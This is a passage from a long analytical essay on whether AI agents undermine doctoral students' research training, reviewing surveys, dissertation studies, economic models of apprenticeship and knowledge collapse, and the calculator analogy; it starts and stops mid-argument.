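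This would take only a small difference in behaviour. Suppose 300 of 1,000 students are going into academia, and AI has no effect on anyone's skill or career. If 25% of those 300 and 30% of the other 700 have AI write their abstracts, there will be 285 users, of whom 75 (26%) will become academics. Of the 715 non-users, 225 (31%) will become academics. The users are about 16% less likely to enter academia, which is almost the difference Gross and colleagues found.

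Many students had reasons to change their plans while they were writing. Harvard's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that a third of the surveyed young scientists who had been planning academic research careers changed their minds in the spring of 2025, as the government tightened its policies on science funding and international students. In a 2025 survey by Nature, 86% of doctoral students were worried about living costs. These pressures affected users and non-users alike, so they can't directly explain the difference between the two groups, but they could explain it indirectly if students who had given up on academia then put less effort into their dissertations.

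Going into industry is also weak evidence of poor training. Camille Dickson-Deane of the University of Technology Sydney points out in 李's report that industry has more jobs than academia and usually pays better. Many industry jobs require research skill, and some employers may have preferred graduates who were used to working with AI.

The link between AI writing and careers was weaker among graduates who took their first degree abroad. If AI writing usually meant that a student had learned less, one might expect a similar link in both groups. The weaker link would make sense if more of these students used AI to help with their English, although visas and job markets in their home countries also affect where they work.

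All of these careers are limited as evidence because of when they began. An American doctorate usually takes five years or more, so most people who graduated in 2026 started before ChatGPT existed. They learned to read papers, write code and run experiments before a model could do much of that work for them, and wrote their theses afterwards. Students who have had capable agents since their first year have not graduated yet.

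### What students say

Students' own accounts cover more than their writing. Nature's survey, from May and June 2025, had 3,785 respondents in 107 countries. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports that about a third were in Europe, a third were in Asia, and only 15% were studying in the United States. Of all respondents, 53% used AI tools in their research daily or weekly.

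Many of the students surveyed were uneasy about using AI. Three-quarters thought it could help students work more efficiently, and 71% found it acceptable as a support for their studies. But 81% did not fully trust the tools, and 65% worried that AI weakens thinking, research and writing skills, according to Briefly's extracts from Nature's article. These answers are good evidence that students have heard the argument about lost skills and find it believable, but weak evidence that they have lost any, because learners are bad at judging their own learning and the question was about AI in general.

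*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* uses the same survey to examine how comfortable students were with using AI for five tasks. It uses a statistical method to sort students into four groups with similar patterns of answers.

| Group | Share | Finding and summarising papers | Writing, data work and designing experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 44% | Fairly comfortable | Much less comfortable |
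| Status quo | 34% | Mildly uncomfortable | Strongly uncomfortable |
| All-purpose | 16% | Very comfortable | Comfortable |
| Undecided | 7% | Mostly "don't know" | Mostly "don't know" |

The largest group of students want to keep the tasks that feel like their own contribution and are happy to hand over some of the reading. This boundary makes sense for deciding who deserves credit, but it is less useful for choosing what to practise, since students also learn from close reading.

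Students in their first two years did not differ detectably from later ones in how comfortable they were delegating to AI. If growing up with AI makes people more comfortable with it, the effect was not visible by mid-2025. Respondents volunteered after seeing the survey on Nature's website or in its emails, and students with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Students' comfort with delegating may also not match what they do, since people sometimes use tools they disapprove of.

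A smaller survey, *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026), asked about actual use and found that 79 of 83 thesis writers on professional graduate programmes had used AI. Of those 79, 89% had used it to understand and organise earlier literature, 78% to draft or rewrite text, 62% to develop research questions or claims, and 61% to analyse data. The 62% is the most striking figure because choosing the question is close to the centre of research judgement, but that category covers everything from testing an idea on a chatbot to accepting one from it.

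When the same people described AI's role, 73% chose an editor that helps organise thinking, and 34% chose "a tool that writes for me". The paper takes this as a sign that students mostly experienced AI as a thinking partner. That may be right, but more than twice as many had used AI to draft or rewrite text as said it wrote for them, and it is easy to describe one's own habits flatteringly.

### What they tell each other

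People may be franker about using AI when they post under a pseudonym. In *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills*, de Freitas, Alves and colleagues (2026) searched five Reddit forums for discussions of AI in graduate research. They found 1,383 posts and analysed the 54 relevant to computing, along with their comments. People talked about using models for code more often than for writing, and a study of dissertation prose would miss the coding.

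The commenters mostly objected to accepting a model's output without checking it, rather than to using a model. One described a bibliography in which four of the ten sources did not exist. Others warned that students who hand over the debugging or the reading get the result without learning the skill. De Freitas and colleagues point out that students need programming and critical thinking skills to check a model's work, but using the model may keep them from developing those skills.

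Some students had set their own rules for delegating. They wrote the parts of a program that determined whether the results were correct and let a model write the routine parts, or they delegated only what they could have done and checked alone. A few students with dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said that AI made research work accessible to them. Without delegating, these students might have done much less work rather than gained more practice.

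These accounts show how students use AI and what they fear, but not how common any of it is. People who post about a problem are not typical, and readers can't check their stories. Experienced researchers report similarly mixed feelings. Anthropic's own engineers and researchers described both wider abilities and a fear of losing skills in a study the company published in December 2025.

### What supervisors know

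Supervisors can judge a student's learning better than a survey can measure it, but there seems to be no large survey of what individual supervisors have noticed. The nearest evidence comes from their institutions. Times Higher Education's *Two-thirds of universities report AI use among doctoral students* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of 217 European universities said their doctoral students used AI in their research, and a quarter did not know whether theirs did. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed the deans of graduate schools at leading American science universities and described "uneven adoption, incomplete governance".

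In a post on a statistics blog, *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* (2025), one supervisor refuses to examine students who use generative AI for their writing. The writer also thinks supervisors should be less relieved to stop editing drafts, since they will now spend the time reading AI-generated text. A muddled paragraph often shows a supervisor that the student has misunderstood a method, and a supervisor who receives only smooth paragraphs loses that warning.

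### The stock–formation gap

Neither the near-census of dissertations nor the survey of almost 3,800 students measured what the students learned. Fan calls this problem the *stock–formation gap*. Stock is the skill people already have, and formation is the process of acquiring it. Records of AI use mostly show skilled people using their stock, while the experiments that measure formation are small.

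In her notation, *Y* is what a person produces with AI, such as a program or a chapter. What they can do without AI is *K*<sub>0</sub> at the start of some period and *K*<sub>1</sub> at the end, so what they learned is Δ*K* = *K*<sub>1</sub> − *K*<sub>0</sub>. Alice and Bob had the same *Y* but very different Δ*K*, so a record of *Y* would not show the difference in what they learned.

AI companies have a lot of data on *Y*. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, of which 47% were "direct", meaning the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further discussion. Students most often delegated creating things (40%) and analysing them (30%), the kinds of work that teachers usually consider most advanced. This suggests a lot of substitute use. But a conversation would look much the same whether a first-year student was avoiding a new method or one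 of Karamanis's colleagues was saving an hour on a familiar one.

The experiments have the opposite limitation. They measure what people can do without AI, but with at most about a thousand participants, over minutes or weeks, on tasks the experimenters chose. Fan found two large datasets that include both signs of AI use and some measure of skill. They come from ALEKS and Codeforces, which already tested or rated their users. She found no large-scale study that linked people's conversations with general-purpose chatbots, which students use most, to their own later performance without AI.

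The dissertation study covers the usage side of this gap. Its data come from finished text, which gives a hint of who wrote it, but include neither *K*<sub>0</sub> nor *K*<sub>1</sub>. Nature's survey collected students' opinions about Δ*K* but did not measure it.

### The study that would join the two

Fan proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their permission, to tests they take without AI. Researchers would also randomly assign some people to get answers from the assistant and others to get hints, feedback, or an evaluation of their own attempt. Comparing these groups would show which kind of help leads to more learning. The records would help explain why by showing how students used the help, since a student can read hints passively or argue with a finished answer.

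For doctoral students, such a study might begin in the first month. Everyone would take tests without AI on tasks close to research: finding planted errors in an analysis, reproducing a result from an unfamiliar paper, and ranking several possible projects and defending the ranking. They would then use their assigned version of the assistant in their ordinary work and take new versions of the tests every year, including after they graduate.

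The biggest experiments on school mathematics and fractions found losses of about 0.2 SD. By a rough calculation, an experiment comparing two versions of the assistant would need about 400 students in each group to detect a difference that small, or about 200 if scores on the first test predict later ones well. No single department has that many new students, but a few dozen departments together would.

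Requarth objects that nobody could make enough scientists write with or without AI for a decade. Fan's design partly avoids this problem because every student gets an assistant and only its behaviour differs. But a student who gets hints could still open another chatbot and ask for the answer, and Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people off AI for even an hour. The models would also change several times before the first students graduated.

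Measuring judgement would be harder still. Researchers know which errors they planted, but it may take them ten years to find out which of five projects was worth doing. They could use experienced scientists' rankings instead, as the patent trial used expert graders, although experts often disagree about what is promising.

Most doctoral students finishing now began before capable agents existed, so they are the best available comparison for those who started this year. Departments could easily give them the tests, without AI, before they leave and keep the scores. In a few years nearly every new graduate will have trained with agents, and it will be too late to collect that baseline.

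## Why might students and supervisors delegate more than is good for science?

As an illustration, suppose that a doctoral project yields one paper whichever way the student does it:

- By hand, the project takes twelve months and the student learns a lot.
- With an agent, it takes three months and the student learns a little.

Delegating to AI could even be better for the student's education, if they spent the nine months it saves learning something else. But they could spend those months on three more papers, and committees find it much easier to count papers than to measure skill. This is the main reason to believe premise 4, that existing incentives will not correct the loss. Economists have also modelled how AI could stop one generation from training the next. These models fit universities less well, because universities subsidise training and exist partly to provide it.

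### Who gains from a faster paper

| | What the slow way offers | What the fast way offers |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Skill that is useful for a whole career | Up to four papers a year for the next job application |
| Supervisor | A more capable collaborator in later years | More papers before the next grant or promotion decision |
| University | A reputation for good graduates, which takes years to build | More publications this year |
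| Later employer | A researcher who can work unaided | A longer list of papers to judge by |

Researchers were under pressure to publish long before AI. Counting papers was a tolerable way to judge young researchers as long as hardly anyone could write a good one without learning a fair amount. AI agents make that possible, so the number of papers is now a much weaker measure of a researcher, but researchers are still rewarded for publishing more.

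Suppose a hundred students apply for ten posts and the committees rank them by number of papers. If only one student uses an AI agent, that student ranks first. If they all use agents, they each have four times as many papers, but the committees are no better able to choose between them and all the students know less. Any student who then stopped using an agent alone would have fewer papers than the others and would risk missing out on a post.

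This race could partly correct itself. Once every applicant has a dozen papers, the count hardly distinguishes them, and committees have a reason to look at something else, such as how well candidates answer hard questions about their own work. But committees may take years to change, and a new student has to guess what they will want in five years.

Students have their own reason to learn, since skill should help them later, but that benefit is distant and depends on an employer recognising the skill. Students are also bad at judging how much they are learning, so some may delegate work they would have done themselves had they known how much learning they would lose.

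Supervisors benefit from a student's skill mainly while the student stays. A supervisor who expects to work with a student for four more years has a good reason to prefer that the student learn the slow way, because a fourth-year student who knows the field is very useful. That reason weakens as agents learn to do a fourth-year student's work.

Other people also benefit from what a student learns. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that employers are reluctant to pay for general training, which teaches skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the person afterwards. Research judgement is a general skill, and most doctoral students leave academia. It also benefits people who never employ the researcher, such as colleagues who build on their results and students they later teach. Nobody pays Bob for those benefits, so even a well-informed Bob might learn less than would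 be best for science.

### Paying for training with routine work

Professional firms have traditionally avoided Becker's problem by giving beginners routine work that earns money. In *The AI Becker problem*, a post on the blog Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano writes that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts. The lawyer accepts lower pay in return for training, and the firm recovers its costs before the lawyer can leave.

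Academics sometimes make a similar exchange. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018), Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University, recalls working as an undergraduate for a professor he calls his "hero". He says he spent much of that time looking for typos, which was not what he wanted to learn.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask what happens to this exchange when AI does the routine work. They assume that novices cannot afford training or make a binding promise to pay for it later, so novices work in return for it. The expert teaches them slowly to keep them useful and stop them from leaving too soon.

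AI then has two effects. It makes a novice less valuable, because a machine can do the simplest tasks almost for free. It may also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives the expert more to teach and more to gain from an advanced trainee. The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio:

*R* = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

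If *R* is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. If *R* is below *e*, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a novice works without pay, can leave at any time, and will produce *Y* a year once fully trained. People discount future income at a rate of *r* a year. With *s* years of training left, the novice will stay only if they could produce no more than *Ye*<sup>−*rs*</sup> a year alone. An expert who teaches up to that limit for *T* years gets work with a present value of *YTe*<sup>−*rT*</sup>. This value is largest when *T* = 1/*r*, in which case the novice starts at an output of *Y*/*e* a year.

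AI that produces less than *Y*/*e* doesn't change this plan, because the novice would start above that level anyway. With better AI, the expert must teach more at the outset, so less knowledge remains to exchange for the novice's work. Training then lasts only ln(*R*)/*r* years. The table shows the consequences if AI doesn't make fully trained people any more productive.

| *R* | Length of training, compared with before AI | Value to the expert, compared with before AI |
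|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 69% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 73% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 24% |

In this version, *e* is the point where the damage begins, and the expert loses little until AI nearly matches a trained person. But taking on a novice also requires an initial investment of time and money, and the expert will stop taking on novices once their work no longer makes up for it. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, likewise warns that collapse is a particular risk where this investment is large.

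Karamanis thinks that boring work may itself teach the student, but in Garicano and Rayo's model, novices do it mainly in exchange for teaching. AI could therefore reduce training even if checking for typos teaches nothing. In the model, AI could also benefit novices, because experts had been stretching out training to get more work from them. A student who spends fewer years on chores and learns as much is better off, as long as somebody is still willing to teach them.

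Nobody yet knows the size of *R* in any profession. When Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, asked Garicano for evidence, he replied that the paper was theoretical and invited others to measure *R*. His interviewer worried that any estimate would be out of date within three years.

The model also assumes that AI takes over the tasks that novices find easy first, then harder ones. Garicano told Epoch AI that things would be different if AI did the hard tasks and anybody could correct its small mistakes. In research, AI models now prove theorems that defeated experts, but Schwartz needed his expertise to find the mistake in Claude's central formula. *R* could therefore be close to 1 in one part of a field and very high in another.

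### Fewer places with the best teachers

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses an economic model to follow the effects over several generations. In the current version of the model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices acquire the tacit knowledge of the expert they work for. Each expert's project includes *N* units of routine work. Machines can do *I* of these units, so each working expert hires *N* − *I* novices.

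An expert hires more than one novice, so the best experts can train the whole next generation and the weakest train nobody. Average skill therefore rises, and output eventually grows each generation by a factor of

(*N* − *I*)<sup>*θ*</sup>

where *θ* is larger if the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

Now suppose that machines become able to do another Δ units of the routine work. The best experts hire fewer novices, and the others go to weaker experts who previously had none. Ide compares output *t* generations later with what it would have been without the new machines:

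output with the new machines ÷ output without them = (*m*/*h*)<sup>Δ</sup> × *q*<sup>−(1−*θ*)</sup> × *q*<sup>*θt*</sup>

Here *m*/*h* is the productivity of machines relative to novices, and *q* is the share of each expert's places for novices that remains. The first two terms are immediate gains from better machines and from weaker experts starting their own projects. The third is a loss that grows every generation, because more people have learned from weaker teachers and pass on less.

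In the example Ide uses for his graphs, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. His formula then gives an immediate 68% gain in output, after which output loses about 16% each generation relative to where it would have been without the new machines. By the third generation, it is slightly below that level.

Every novice in Ide's model still gets hands-on practice. In research, the equivalent would be a leading group that uses agents and takes two doctoral students instead of five, while the other three learn from less able supervisors. Those three might be willing to pay for their places, since the training would be worth a lot to them later, but they have no money and their wages cannot fall below zero. The supervisor therefore has no reason to consider their loss. Ide finds that the new machines make society worse off overall if people care enough about the future.

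Ide estimated the possible cost in the 2025 version, which used a somewhat different model:

fall in yearly growth, in percentage points = 100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *ax*<sup>1/*θ*</sup>)<sup>*θ*/*T*</sup>]

He assumed that US output per person would otherwise grow by 2% a year (*g*), that 65% of this growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge (*x*), that people spend 20 years at each career stage (*T*), and that *θ* is 0.5. If AI automates 5% of entry-level tasks (*a*), growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points a year. If it automates 30%, growth falls by about 0.35 points a year, and output would be about 14% lower by 2100 than without AI, even with an immediate 7% gain from using it.

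Ide says that this calculation is not a forecast and leaves out AI's effect on innovation. That is a large omission for research, where models have already solved well-known open problems. He also assumes that every entry-level task teaches something, and acknowledges that automating tasks that teach nothing would not cause this harm.

The result could reverse if AI lets the best experts run so many more projects that they hire more novices in total, despite needing fewer for each project. Schwartz already runs several projects at once, though Claude does much of the work that might have gone to students. Ide thinks early evidence from firms fits displacement better than expansion, but that evidence doesn't show whether the displaced juniors ended up with weaker teachers, as his mechanism requires.

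His assumption that novices absorb an expert's skill by working alongside them is also optimistic, because people do not reliably learn from watching. But he cites evidence that being nearby helps. At one Fortune 500 company, younger engineers who shared a workplace with more experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

### When advice replaces effort

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider knowledge that a whole community shares. A doctor needs general knowledge of how a disease works and specific knowledge of the patient. In the paper's model, specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. People who work to understand their own case also discover a little that is useful to everybody. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, gets a working system and could also write up the solution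 for other engineers.

The model works in three steps. First, people choose how much effort *e* to make (here *e* means effort, not the constant). The accuracy of what they know about their own case is

*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub> + *λe* + *τ*

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is what they know at the start, *λ* is how much they learn from a unit of effort, and *τ* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Extra accuracy matters less to someone who already knows a lot. Better advice therefore reduces the benefit of effort, and people make less of it.

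Next, the community pools what its *n* members have discovered. Its stock of general knowledge *X* changes according to

1/*X*<sub>next</sub> = 1/(*X* + *γne*) + *D*

where *γ* is how much general knowledge comes from a unit of effort, and *D* is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. One person's contribution is too small to affect *X* noticeably, so people ignore it when deciding how hard to work.

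Finally, less general knowledge makes specific knowledge less useful, which reduces effort again. If a 1% fall in the benefit of effort reduces effort by more than 4%, the community can fall into a trap in which effort and general knowledge both decline towards zero. Once AI advice is accurate enough, this happens no matter how much the community knew at the start. If effort falls by less than that, there is no such trap, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge.

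Each person benefits from better advice at first, so nobody has a reason to refuse it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that under fairly mild conditions, long-run welfare is highest when the accuracy of AI advice is limited, and they consider having a regulator reduce it.

Something similar could happen in research. A student who spends two weeks on a confusing sign convention fixes her own calculation and may warn the next student about it. If an agent silently fixes the calculation, nobody warns the next student. But several of the model's assumptions make collapse more likely than it would be in a university.

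The people in the model live for only one period. They leave general knowledge to their successors, but nobody builds up skill over a career or teaches a student. If generations overlapped, researchers who trained before AI could pass on what they know for decades, which would at least slow a decline. Someone with a forty-year career also has more reason to learn something that will be useful later. But the model also leaves out tacit knowledge, which a community could lose even while its written knowledge survived.

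People in the model also learn only to improve their decisions. Many researchers want to understand things for their own sake, and students often choose a doctorate partly for this reason. If curiosity or a degree requirement guaranteed even a little effort from everyone, the second equation would add to general knowledge every period, so general knowledge could never reach zero, though it could still settle at a low level.

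The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge looks the weakest for research in late 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension, and the outcome in which no general knowledge remains disappears as soon as AI contributes any. Better personal advice still shrinks the stock of general knowledge by reducing human effort, but AI's discoveries add to it. In mathematics, where Lean can check proofs, those discoveries might easily outweigh the lost effort. The community would then have more proved theorems, but not necessarily more people who understand them.

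In another extension, AI helps people pool what they have discovered. The main result then holds only if this benefit grows slowly enough as AI's advice improves.

Neither extension accounts for AI teaching students. An AI tool that explains a method or criticises an attempt could increase what a student learns from an hour of effort, which would mean a larger *λ* and perhaps a larger *γ*. Contractor and Reyes's trial is some evidence that this happens. For students who use AI this way, the equations are wrong to treat it only as a substitute for effort.

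### When cheaper AI creates more to learn from

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival model in which AI can either increase or reduce learning. Workers learn by performing tasks and become managers once they have enough skill. AI can take over existing tasks, but it also helps managers create new ones. Workers learn at a rate proportional to the number of tasks people still perform.

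If workers can learn enough on the job, the same economy can settle in either of two states. In one, skilled managers use cheap AI to create many new tasks. Workers learn quickly from those tasks and become skilled managers themselves, so cheaper AI increases learning. In the other, AI has already taken over most entry-level tasks, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. Workers are better off in the first state, but no single firm or worker can move the economy there.

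In a research group, opening up new problems is the equivalent of creating tasks. Students could have more to work on than before if their supervisor's agents make five new directions possible, but they would have less if the agents only finish existing projects. Mathematicians such as Baker and Tao disagree about whether mathematics is running short of good problems.

The two possibilities require a more careful policy than making AI expensive. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones. A general tax on AI would discourage both automation and the creation of new tasks.

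They also point out a limit of Garicano and Rayo's model, which includes only the expert and the novice. It can predict when those two will stop finding training worthwhile, but it leaves out any loss to other people. The models of Ide, Acemoglu's team and Afrouzi's team all include such losses, so they are closer to the claim that researchers delegate more than is good for *science*.

### How universities differ from firms

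A doctoral student often doesn't have to do routine work in exchange for training, since a fellowship or department may cover their living costs. Garicano and Rayo's problem is much less serious for that student, who can spend a year producing little that is useful to others. It is more serious when a supervisor's grant funds the student and the funder expects results. The student is then more like a junior lawyer, and the supervisor may reasonably ask whether an AI agent would be cheaper.

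Subsidies make it less likely that doctoral training will disappear, but they can't ensure that students like Bob learn.

Because training is an official aim of universities, they can set requirements that an employer might find too costly, including examinations without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues expect such standards, for example minimum years of medical training, to make effort less sensitive to incentives, which would help prevent collapse. But a student can still spend the required years delegating work to AI.

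In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests that universities could also help other employers by teaching broad principles that make graduates more useful than AI alone from their first day at work. Universities would then do more of the training that firms used to provide, but this would not help them train their own doctoral students, who still have to learn from somebody how to do research.

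Ide's model fits doctoral training fairly well in that many students want the few places with the best supervisors and can't buy them. But the number of places also depends on scholarships, teaching needs and university policy, so a leading group might keep five students even if it had routine work for only two.

Science also differs from the community in Acemoglu and colleagues' model because it rewards people for sharing general knowledge. Researchers get credit for publishing discoveries, which gives them a reason to produce work that others can use. They get much less credit for reporting a failed approach, refereeing carefully or explaining a field's unwritten knowledge to a newcomer. If delegation reduces shared knowledge in universities, these contributions will probably decline first, and a count of papers would not show the decline.

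### Demand for junior researchers

Most of the evidence on hiring comes from firms. Ide cites a study in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. Another study found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Garicano told Epoch AI that firms seem to be cutting junior jobs mainly by hiring fewer people, so beginners may never get a first job even without layoffs.

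But one study that Ide cites found higher employment and wages among younger workers after AI spread, and a Danish study found little effect on earnings despite widespread use of chatbots. Some of the firms may also have been correcting for overhiring a few years earlier.

For universities, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Systematically Biased's *AI, Productivity and Apprenticeship*, a blog post by a business-school teacher, reports that some senior researchers have quietly begun using agents instead of research assistants for literature reviews, data collection and coding. Some spend about as much on AI as a postdoctoral researcher would cost. This shows that agents and junior researchers can now compete for the same money, though not that these senior researchers would otherwise have hired a postdoc.

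A fall in the number of doctoral places would be hard to interpret. American science funding became less certain in 2025, just as agents were improving, and either change could make supervisors take fewer students. It would be more useful to compare students paid from their supervisors' research grants with students who have their own fellowships, in the same fields and years. If agents are replacing students as cheap labour, the number of grant-funded students should fall faster, because a supervisor can often spend grant money on something else but can't spend a student's fellowship on computing time.

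## Which research skills are still worth learning?

Few scientists can still work out a square root by hand or use a table of logarithms, and hardly anyone thinks science is worse for it. Losing a skill matters only if people still need it. Some researchers think that much of what Bob failed to learn will soon be as unnecessary as log tables, and that students could spend the time on something better.

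### The case for letting skills go

A doctorate lasts only a few years, so students who spend time on one skill have less time for others. If an agent can write a student's analysis code, it may be more useful to compare Alice with a third student, who delegates the code and spends the saved year on physics, than with Bob.

This argument is also a reason to doubt that unaided performance is the right measure of learning. We don't judge accountants by how well they work without spreadsheets, and a researcher who will always have an agent may not need to do well without one. But unaided tests still matter for any skill that researchers use to check the agent's work.

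Six physicists at MIT and CERN argue in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, first posted in March 2026, that writing the code for an analysis teaches a student little after a brief initial phase. A typical analysis takes up most of a student's or postdoc's time at an institution and involves thousands of lines of code that closely resemble the code in dozens of other analyses. With agents, students could concentrate on physical intuition, the theory behind a measurement, asking good questions, and judging whether a result is trustworthy. Professors and postdocs already work this way, so students would just start earlier.

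The same physicists insist that programming must remain a core skill, because somebody has to read and check the agent's code. They don't explain how students would learn to read code well while writing little of it. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who used an agent understood their program less well than students who had to write theirs. Professors can supervise code they didn't write, but most of them had already written a lot of code themselves.

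### Directing agents as a skill

Students who delegate may also learn new skills. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) describes a project in which one researcher directed several models through most of a study. The models extracted 1,071 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, matched them to textbook passages, wrote new questions and graded both sets. The researcher's work shifted from writing questions to specifying what the models should do, designing checks, recovering when tools failed, and tracing where each piece of data came from.

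These are real skills, but the project also shows how much they depend on older ones. The two models that graded the questions gave the new ones slightly higher average marks than the real SAT questions. Someone who knew only how to direct agents might have concluded that AI writes better tests than professionals do. An suspected that the models gave higher marks to questions written in a style like their own, and compared the two sets on each of 24 criteria. The new questions matched the real ones on only 9 to 12 criteria, depending on the grader and the method of comparison, and fell short on criteria such as depth and difficulty.

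Noticing that an average might be misleading takes research judgement. Directing AI agents gives people many chances to use that judgement, but nobody seems to have tested whether beginners can acquire it that way.

### Scientists on both sides

In October 2026 the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily asked six scientists whether AI would weaken people's research ability. Chen Xiaole, a pharmaceutical scientist at Fujian Medical University, said it would not. Isolating one active peptide, a short chain of amino acids, used to take weeks or months, and a complex sample could match more than a hundred candidate sequences that researchers had to check one at a time. AI screening lets them decide early which ones are worth pursuing. Zhang Zhengde of the Institute of High Energy Physics said AI also helps because physicists who want it to help run an experiment have to turn knowledge they had only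 from experience into explicit rules and limits. Students could presumably learn from those rules too.

Luo Tao, a hydraulic engineer at Northwest A&F University, is more worried. Luo sees more and more graduate students asking an AI model for a thesis topic, and finds the suggestions polished but mostly recombinations of existing work. In Luo's research on a type of dam concrete, good questions tend to start with an odd crack or a reading that makes no sense. Miao Dongjing of the National Institute of Metrology thinks that people who get used to accepting AI results first lose their sense of where an error might be, and only later the ability to correct one.

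Researchers who are worried about AI and those who are hopeful about it would hand over much the same tasks. Ye Tao of the China University of Mining and Technology, who is worried, would let AI screen papers, help with code and organise data, but would still choose the question and method and decide what an experiment proves. Chen Xi of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is hopeful, maps the brains of zebrafish larvae from 22,887 thin slices and uses a model to question assumptions. When Chen Xi asked what would follow if the errors in aligning the slices were systematic instead of random, the model listed possible causes, such as image distortion and uneven staining, which the team then had to check.

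They disagree mainly about whether people will keep making the important decisions themselves once it is easy to hand them to AI tools. The six scientists described their experience and did not provide measurements. Chen Xiaole and Karamanis also both learned to do research without AI first.

### What calculators did to arithmetic

The education writer Leon Furze says the objection he hears most often is that AI is just like a calculator (*What Happens to Expertise When Students Skip the Struggle?*). Researchers have studied calculators in schools for decades, so there is evidence for assessing this comparison.

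*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 studies and separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. The table gives its results for classes that added calculators to traditional teaching.

| Skill | Calculators allowed in the test | Calculators not allowed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out calculations | Better at all grades and ability levels | Better among low-ability students and average high-school students; no clear change among others |
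| Solving problems | Better at all grades and ability levels | Better in all grades |

The middle column measures what a student can do with a calculator. An earlier review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, also found the clearest gains in computation when the test allowed calculators, and little gain in understanding of concepts.

The right-hand column shows unaided performance, which is surprisingly good. Calculators seem to have done none of the harm that Bastani and colleagues found with a chatbot that gave answers. But Ellington had too little data to tell whether the skills lasted, and no usable data on whether they transferred.

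*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, a later British review by Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), reached a similar conclusion and helps explain it. According to Tes, the review found that calculators don't generally hinder arithmetic, and that they work well when teachers combine them with mental methods. Pupils then tend to use calculators less often and more effectively. The review still advised against daily use in primary school.

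In one project, primary pupils had unrestricted access to calculators. The project's 1991 report, quoted in the Chartered College of Teaching's *The calculator in maths curriculum*, says that most of the children decided they did not want to depend on calculators and that mental calculation flourished. This is the project's own account of its success, so it deserves less weight than the reviews.

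The calculator studies don't show that people can safely lose arithmetic, because the pupils mostly kept it. Schools went on teaching it alongside calculators. The equivalent for research would be a student who learns to analyse data and also has an AI agent.

### A skill that physicists did lose

There seem to be no comparable trials of the software that researchers adopted in earlier decades, such as statistical packages or computer algebra. But in particle physics, a skill did disappear. Analysis programs from older experiments rely on the programming language Fortran and a toolkit called PAW, and the MIT and CERN physicists say that people working in the field no longer have expertise in either.

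This probably did little harm to everyday research, because students learned newer languages and still wrote their own analyses. But it made old data harder to reuse. Agents can now partly solve that problem. They used modern software to analyze archived data from LEP, a collider that CERN closed in 2000, and produced what the physicists believe is the first measurement of its kind from electron-positron collisions.

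Other losses are harder to repair than a forgotten programming language. An analysis may depend on special calibration runs and other inputs that experiments often tracked or documented poorly, and some of these are missing from the public data. Physicists may also have forgotten how the detector behaved.

### Is an agent a different kind of tool?

Earlier tools left people to choose the method. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide whether to divide, and a physicist using Fortran still had to choose how to do the calculation. Students practised making this kind of choice when Rohrer and Taylor mixed different types of problem together. The agents in the particle physics project took over this part of the work. Given a short description of the goal, they chose which collisions to include, how to estimate the uncertainties and how to interpret the result.

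Furze adds that a calculator gives only a number, while a chatbot's answer reads like the work of a competent person. A student can therefore more easily mistake the chatbot's answer for their own understanding.

Some requests, such as asking an agent to put a logarithmic scale on a plot, only replace what older software did, and a student could decide to use an agent only for these. Pupils with calculators didn't have to make that decision because calculators were so limited, but a student with an agent has to make it again with every request, often when tired or close to a deadline.

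### Can anyone tell which work is routine?

To follow the advice to delegate only the routine parts, students must be able to recognise them. Furze thinks it is reasonable to expect this of an expert but not of a novice, who doesn't yet know which parts are difficult. A story Gowers tells in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) supports this view.

When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube. As he reconstructs it half a century later, he wrote down the cubes, subtracted each from the next, and then did the same with the results:

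- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- Differences of those: 6, 6

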